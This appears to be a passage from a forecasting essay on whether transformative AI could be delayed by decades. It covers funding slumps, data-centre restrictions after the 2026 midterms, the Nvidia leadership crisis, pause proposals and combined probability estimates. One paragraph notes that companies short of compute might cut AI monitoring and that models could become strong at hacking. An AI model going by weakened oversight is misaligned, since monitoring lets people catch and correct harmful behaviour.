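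The second was the Democratic victory in the midterms on 3 November. American shares gained more than $1.2 trillion the next day, according to Asianet Newsable's *$1.2 Trillion Added To US Stocks After Midterms*, but the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.56% the day after that. *Democrats' election win spooks AI investors, hammering stocks* (2026) calls this its steepest fall in 19 months and attributes it to fears that Democrats would slow the building of AI infrastructure.

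Nvidia's leadership crisis overlapped with these events, but the dates help to separate them:

| Date | News | Market reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | AI leaders have called for a slower pace | Chip shares fall 6%, then recover in about a week |
| 4 November | Democrats win Congress | The market rises, and the ten-year government bond yield falls below 5% |
| 5 November | Concern grows about limits on data centres | Nasdaq falls 5.56% |
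| 12 November | Huang resigns from Nvidia | Nvidia falls 4.3%; AMD and Broadcom each gain more than 4% |
| 23 November | Huang returns | Nvidia gains about 30%; the market has its best day since April 2025 |

The fall on 5 November is the best evidence that politics affects AI shares. According to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 10% After Jensen Huang Resigns*, Huang didn't apologise to staff for an affair until three days later, although the first reports about a suspected Chinese agent had appeared on 29 October. The apology is therefore an unlikely trigger, and so are interest rates, since bond yields had just fallen.

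Huang's resignation mostly hurt Nvidia and companies that depend on it. The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Slips To 13th Position On Forbes Rich List* reports that CoreWeave fell 8.1% the day he resigned, while Nvidia's rivals gained. When he returned, Nvidia rose about 30%, according to Freedom Bunker's *WTF Is Happening In Markets?* (2026). But the whole market was still $5 trillion below its peak, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*, and Nvidia fell 6% the next day.

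High interest rates and debt explain the autumn's long decline better than they explain any single day's fall. The Federal Reserve had raised rates for the first time since 2023, and long-term government bond yields had reached levels last seen in 2002. CoreWeave's shares and bonds were already falling sharply in mid-October, before the election and the Nvidia scandal, so politics probably made an existing sell-off worse.

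### How much the new limits on data centres could matter

Voters approved nearly every local proposal to restrict data centres in November, including bans or restrictions in at least 14 municipalities in Ohio and moratoriums in eight in Maine. Texas matters far more because it has about 25–30% of planned American data-centre capacity, according to Singh in *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble*. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to stop approving data centres until the state passes a law to protect residents.

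Dan Ives, an investment analyst, estimated after the vote that 10% of the planned American data centres would not be built. If capacity would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, a 10% shortfall would delay it by about six weeks. If Texas built nothing and no other state made up the difference, the shortfall would be roughly 30% and the delay less than five months. These limits would cause a delay of years only if they kept spreading until new construction nearly stopped.

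That seems unlikely at present. Analysts doubt that any legislation could meaningfully stall construction (Hindustan Times, *AI, defense stocks slide as clean energy shares rally*), and analysts expect AI capital spending to stay strong in 2027 (cited in Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

### How one scenario could make another milder

Slower construction might make a funding crisis less likely. Yardeni Research argues that if Democrats slow the build-out, hyperscalers will keep more cash and sell fewer bonds, which would help keep interest rates down. Share prices fit this argument, as Troise found that after the election Amazon and other companies paying for the data centres did better than the companies supplying them.

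A shortage of money could also prevent some of the incidents that lead to regulation. A company with fewer chips runs fewer agents and trains fewer dangerous models. But it might spend less on security, and monitoring is an obvious place to cut because it uses a lot of compute.

If models failed to generalise to tasks that cannot be checked, the risk of incidents would fall by less than one might expect. It is easy to check whether an agent has broken into a computer, so models could become excellent at hacking while remaining poor at strategy. Governments might then have good reasons to restrict AI that was still far from transformative.

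Governments and large companies might replace lost investment. Nvidia, for example, has agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* describes how its author lowered the estimated chance of a large fall in AI investment and shares from 90% to 40%, because technology leaders had gained influence over the US government so quickly. The author also thought a crash might start from a much higher level of investment, so even a large cut could leave spending above its level at the time.

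Scarcity would also encourage researchers to find cheaper methods. These would shorten the delay from a slump, but they could frighten investors at first. In the spring, Google's TurboQuant, a method for running models with far less memory, set off a fall in memory-chip shares. Moonshot AI's cheaper Kimi K3 model contributed to another fall in July.

### Would a pause become an AI winter?

On 30 November, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argued that a pause in AI development would probably turn into an AI winter. The post is an argument against pausing, and its reasoning has four steps:

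1. Only two forces drive AI forward: cheaper computing (Moore's law) and growing investment.
2. Growing investment explains why progress looks exponential, and it depends on momentum.
3. Markets are easily frightened, as the Huang crisis showed, so a pause would break that momentum and restarting would be difficult.
4. Cheaper computing would then be the only force left.

The second step is partly right, since companies have bought much of their progress with larger budgets. But the first step leaves out algorithmic progress, which would continue, even if more slowly.

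The market evidence for the third step is weak. The September fall lasted about a week, and Nvidia's shares jumped as soon as Huang returned. In November, two months after its chief executive had asked the whole industry to slow down, Anthropic priced its shares above the planned range. Investors would not have made that the largest share listing in history if they had expected a slowdown to ruin AI companies. But this year's actual pauses lasted weeks, so nobody knows how investors would react to one that lasted years. During a pause that long, companies would have no better models to sell but would still owe rent on their data centres, and their chips would lose value.

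The fourth step would cause a shorter delay than the word "winter" suggests. On the earlier estimates, AI would reach year-long tasks seven to nine years late if compute grew only as fast as chips got cheaper, or about two years late if algorithms still kept improving at their present rate. A five-year pause followed by a slump that lost another seven years would delay AI by 12 years. A 20-year delay would require a 13-year pause or a slump much deeper than any earlier one.

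Grace (2026) had taken the opposite view three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks there is little risk of AI staying stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Her argument is persuasive about demand, and the railway and telecom busts support it, but it is less informative about how quickly companies could rebuild research teams and supply chains.

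The design of a pause would also matter. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes one in which a company stops its frontier training, moves its researchers to safety work and products, and resumes training if its competitors don't stop too. The company would keep its staff and revenue, so it could restart training much more easily than one that had dismissed its researchers.

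*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan for a global pause, "hopefully lasting decades", in which researchers would work on making AI safe. If governments carried it out, the delay would not depend on investors losing interest.

### Combining the probabilities

The probability of a scenario is the product of the probabilities of its premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. For example, the chance that nobody finds a better training method for decades should be higher if rubrics and AI judges have already failed, because researchers would have run out of the easier solutions. Estimates that ignore this will usually be too low.

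The numbers below only illustrate the method. They are based on the assumption that transformative AI would otherwise arrive within a few years, so a delay of decades means arrival in the late 2040s or later.

| Premise | Investment correction | Regulation | Tasks that cannot be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI funding falls severely: 60% | A severe incident happens and people blame AI: 40% | Skill doesn't carry over: 50% |
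| 2 | Companies cut spending for years: 40% | Rules limit development: 30% | Transformative AI needs the missing skills: 70% |
| 3 | Nobody replaces the money: 40% | Rules bind every capable country: 30% | Rubrics and judges fall short: 50% |
| 4 | Progress needs growing compute: 60% | Rules last for decades: 20% | AI can't solve the problem for researchers: 50% |
| 5 | The slump continues despite demand: 10% | Remaining progress is slow: 50% | Nobody finds a better method for decades: 20% |
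| **All five** | **0.6%** | **0.4%** | **1.8%** |

The chance that at least one scenario causes a delay of decades must lie between two limits:

max(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃) ≤ *P* ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃

It equals the lower limit, 1.8%, if the two less likely scenarios only ever happen together with the most likely one. It equals the upper limit, 2.7%, if no two of them ever happen together. If the scenarios are independent, the formula is

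*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)

which also gives 2.7% after rounding. Independence matters little here because the probabilities are so small. With 20%, 15% and 30% instead, the limits would be 30% and 65%, and independence would give 52%.

If a funding slump is more likely when AI stops becoming more useful, the estimated probability of a slump should be higher to account for this. But the two would then often happen together, so adding their probabilities would count some futures twice.

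The calculation also leaves out futures in which two scenarios together cause a 20-year delay that neither would cause alone. Suppose a milestone is seven years away, a slump halves the pace of progress, and new rules halve it again. Either one alone would delay the milestone by seven years. Together they would delay it by 21 years, because progress would move at a quarter of its normal pace, provided that both lasted the whole time. If a five-year ban and a five-year funding freeze each stopped progress completely and happened at the same time, however, the delay would still be five years. If combinations of slowdowns had a 2% chance of causing a delay of decades, the total probability could rise to 4.7%.

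Some inputs matter much more than others. This table changes one at a time and assumes independence:

| Change | Chance of a delay of decades |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| Severe fall in funding: 60% to 90% | 2.9% |
| Severe incident blamed on AI: 40% to 80% | 3.0% |
| Rules last for decades: 20% to 60% | 3.4% |
| Slump continues despite demand: 10% to 50% | 4.9% |
| Nobody finds a better method: 20% to 67% | 6.7% |

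The 67% is the earlier figure, which assumes that a new method arrives every five years and has a 10% chance of closing the gap each time. The total depends most on how long a problem lasts once it has started, and there are few historical cases from which to estimate this. Doubling the chance of a severe incident barely changes the total, although a crash or a disaster attracts far more attention.

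Long lists of premises can also make almost anything look unlikely. Five premises at 50% each give a combined probability of 3%, but at 80% each they give 33%. A reader who thinks each figure in the table is a little too low could therefore reach a much higher total.

### Published probabilities

Few forecasters have estimated the chance of a delay of decades, and most published figures are for events that are easier to define. The 40% forecast of a crash, for example, is for a fall in investment lasting at least three months. The roughly 50% crash rate after steep industry booms is for share prices, not spending. Probabilities for a lasting, binding limit on AI development are even harder to find.

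The median forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts for 2039 and 2050 imply about a 69% chance that AGI arrives after 2045 or not at all this century, and about a 65% chance for after 2047. These figures are rough, and assume that the probability of AGI having arrived rises in a straight line between 2039 and 2050.

That 65% is the probability of late arrival from any cause. Much of it could reflect a belief that AGI is difficult to build, which is close to the third scenario. For that scenario alone to have a 65% chance, each of its five premises would need a probability of about 92%. The panel's definition requires a system to be commercially available and fairly cheap, so AGI by that definition could arrive well after the first system with the necessary ability.

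People with short timelines give very different figures, usually on the condition that nobody slows AI down. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on that condition. Zvi Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. Neither is predicting that governments or companies will keep going at full speed.

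### Signs to watch

Share prices are a poor guide to which scenario is becoming more likely. On 25 November, Dell's shares fell 7.2% even though the company had raised its sales and profit forecasts for the third time this year, Reuters reported. Spending plans, laws and performance on real work are more useful:

| Scenario | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Investment correction | Several hyperscalers cut capital spending two years in a row, and nobody takes over their projects | Cash from operations covers spending again, and neoclouds can borrow at ordinary rates |
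| Regulation | The United States and China agree on a cap and let inspectors into their data centres | New laws require only audits, reports and liability |
| Tasks that cannot be checked | Success on freelance projects and long research tasks levels off while benchmark scores keep rising | Clients accept most of AI's work, and agents get better at a job by doing it |

CoreWeave will be an early test of whether lenders will keep funding the build-out. It has said it won't sell ordinary bonds at current prices, and on 30 November its banks began selling a loan backed by its contract with Meta. Investors expect the loan to get a much better credit rating than CoreWeave's other debt. If it sells easily, lenders still trust the large customers behind the build-out, even if they doubt the companies that build for them. If loans like this don't sell either, smaller builders will have few places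 left to borrow.

An uneventful 2027 would be weaker evidence for a long delay than many people will claim. In *AI #194*, Zvi warns readers to prepare for a chaotic 2027 but also for a 2029 in which life looks mostly normal. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI is decades away and, if it isn't, a 60% chance that it arrives by the end of 2028. If 2028 ends without AGI, their estimate of the chance that it is decades away should rise only from 5% to about 12%.

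Investors could have a much better reason to leave in the early 2030s than any they had in 2026. *What Happens If We Have Another AI Winter?* cites Epoch AI's finding that training runs about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's are technically feasible by 2030, after which the limits on scaling become severe. If companies completed training runs of that size and still didn't reach AGI, they could not count on another 10,000-fold increase soon afterwards.
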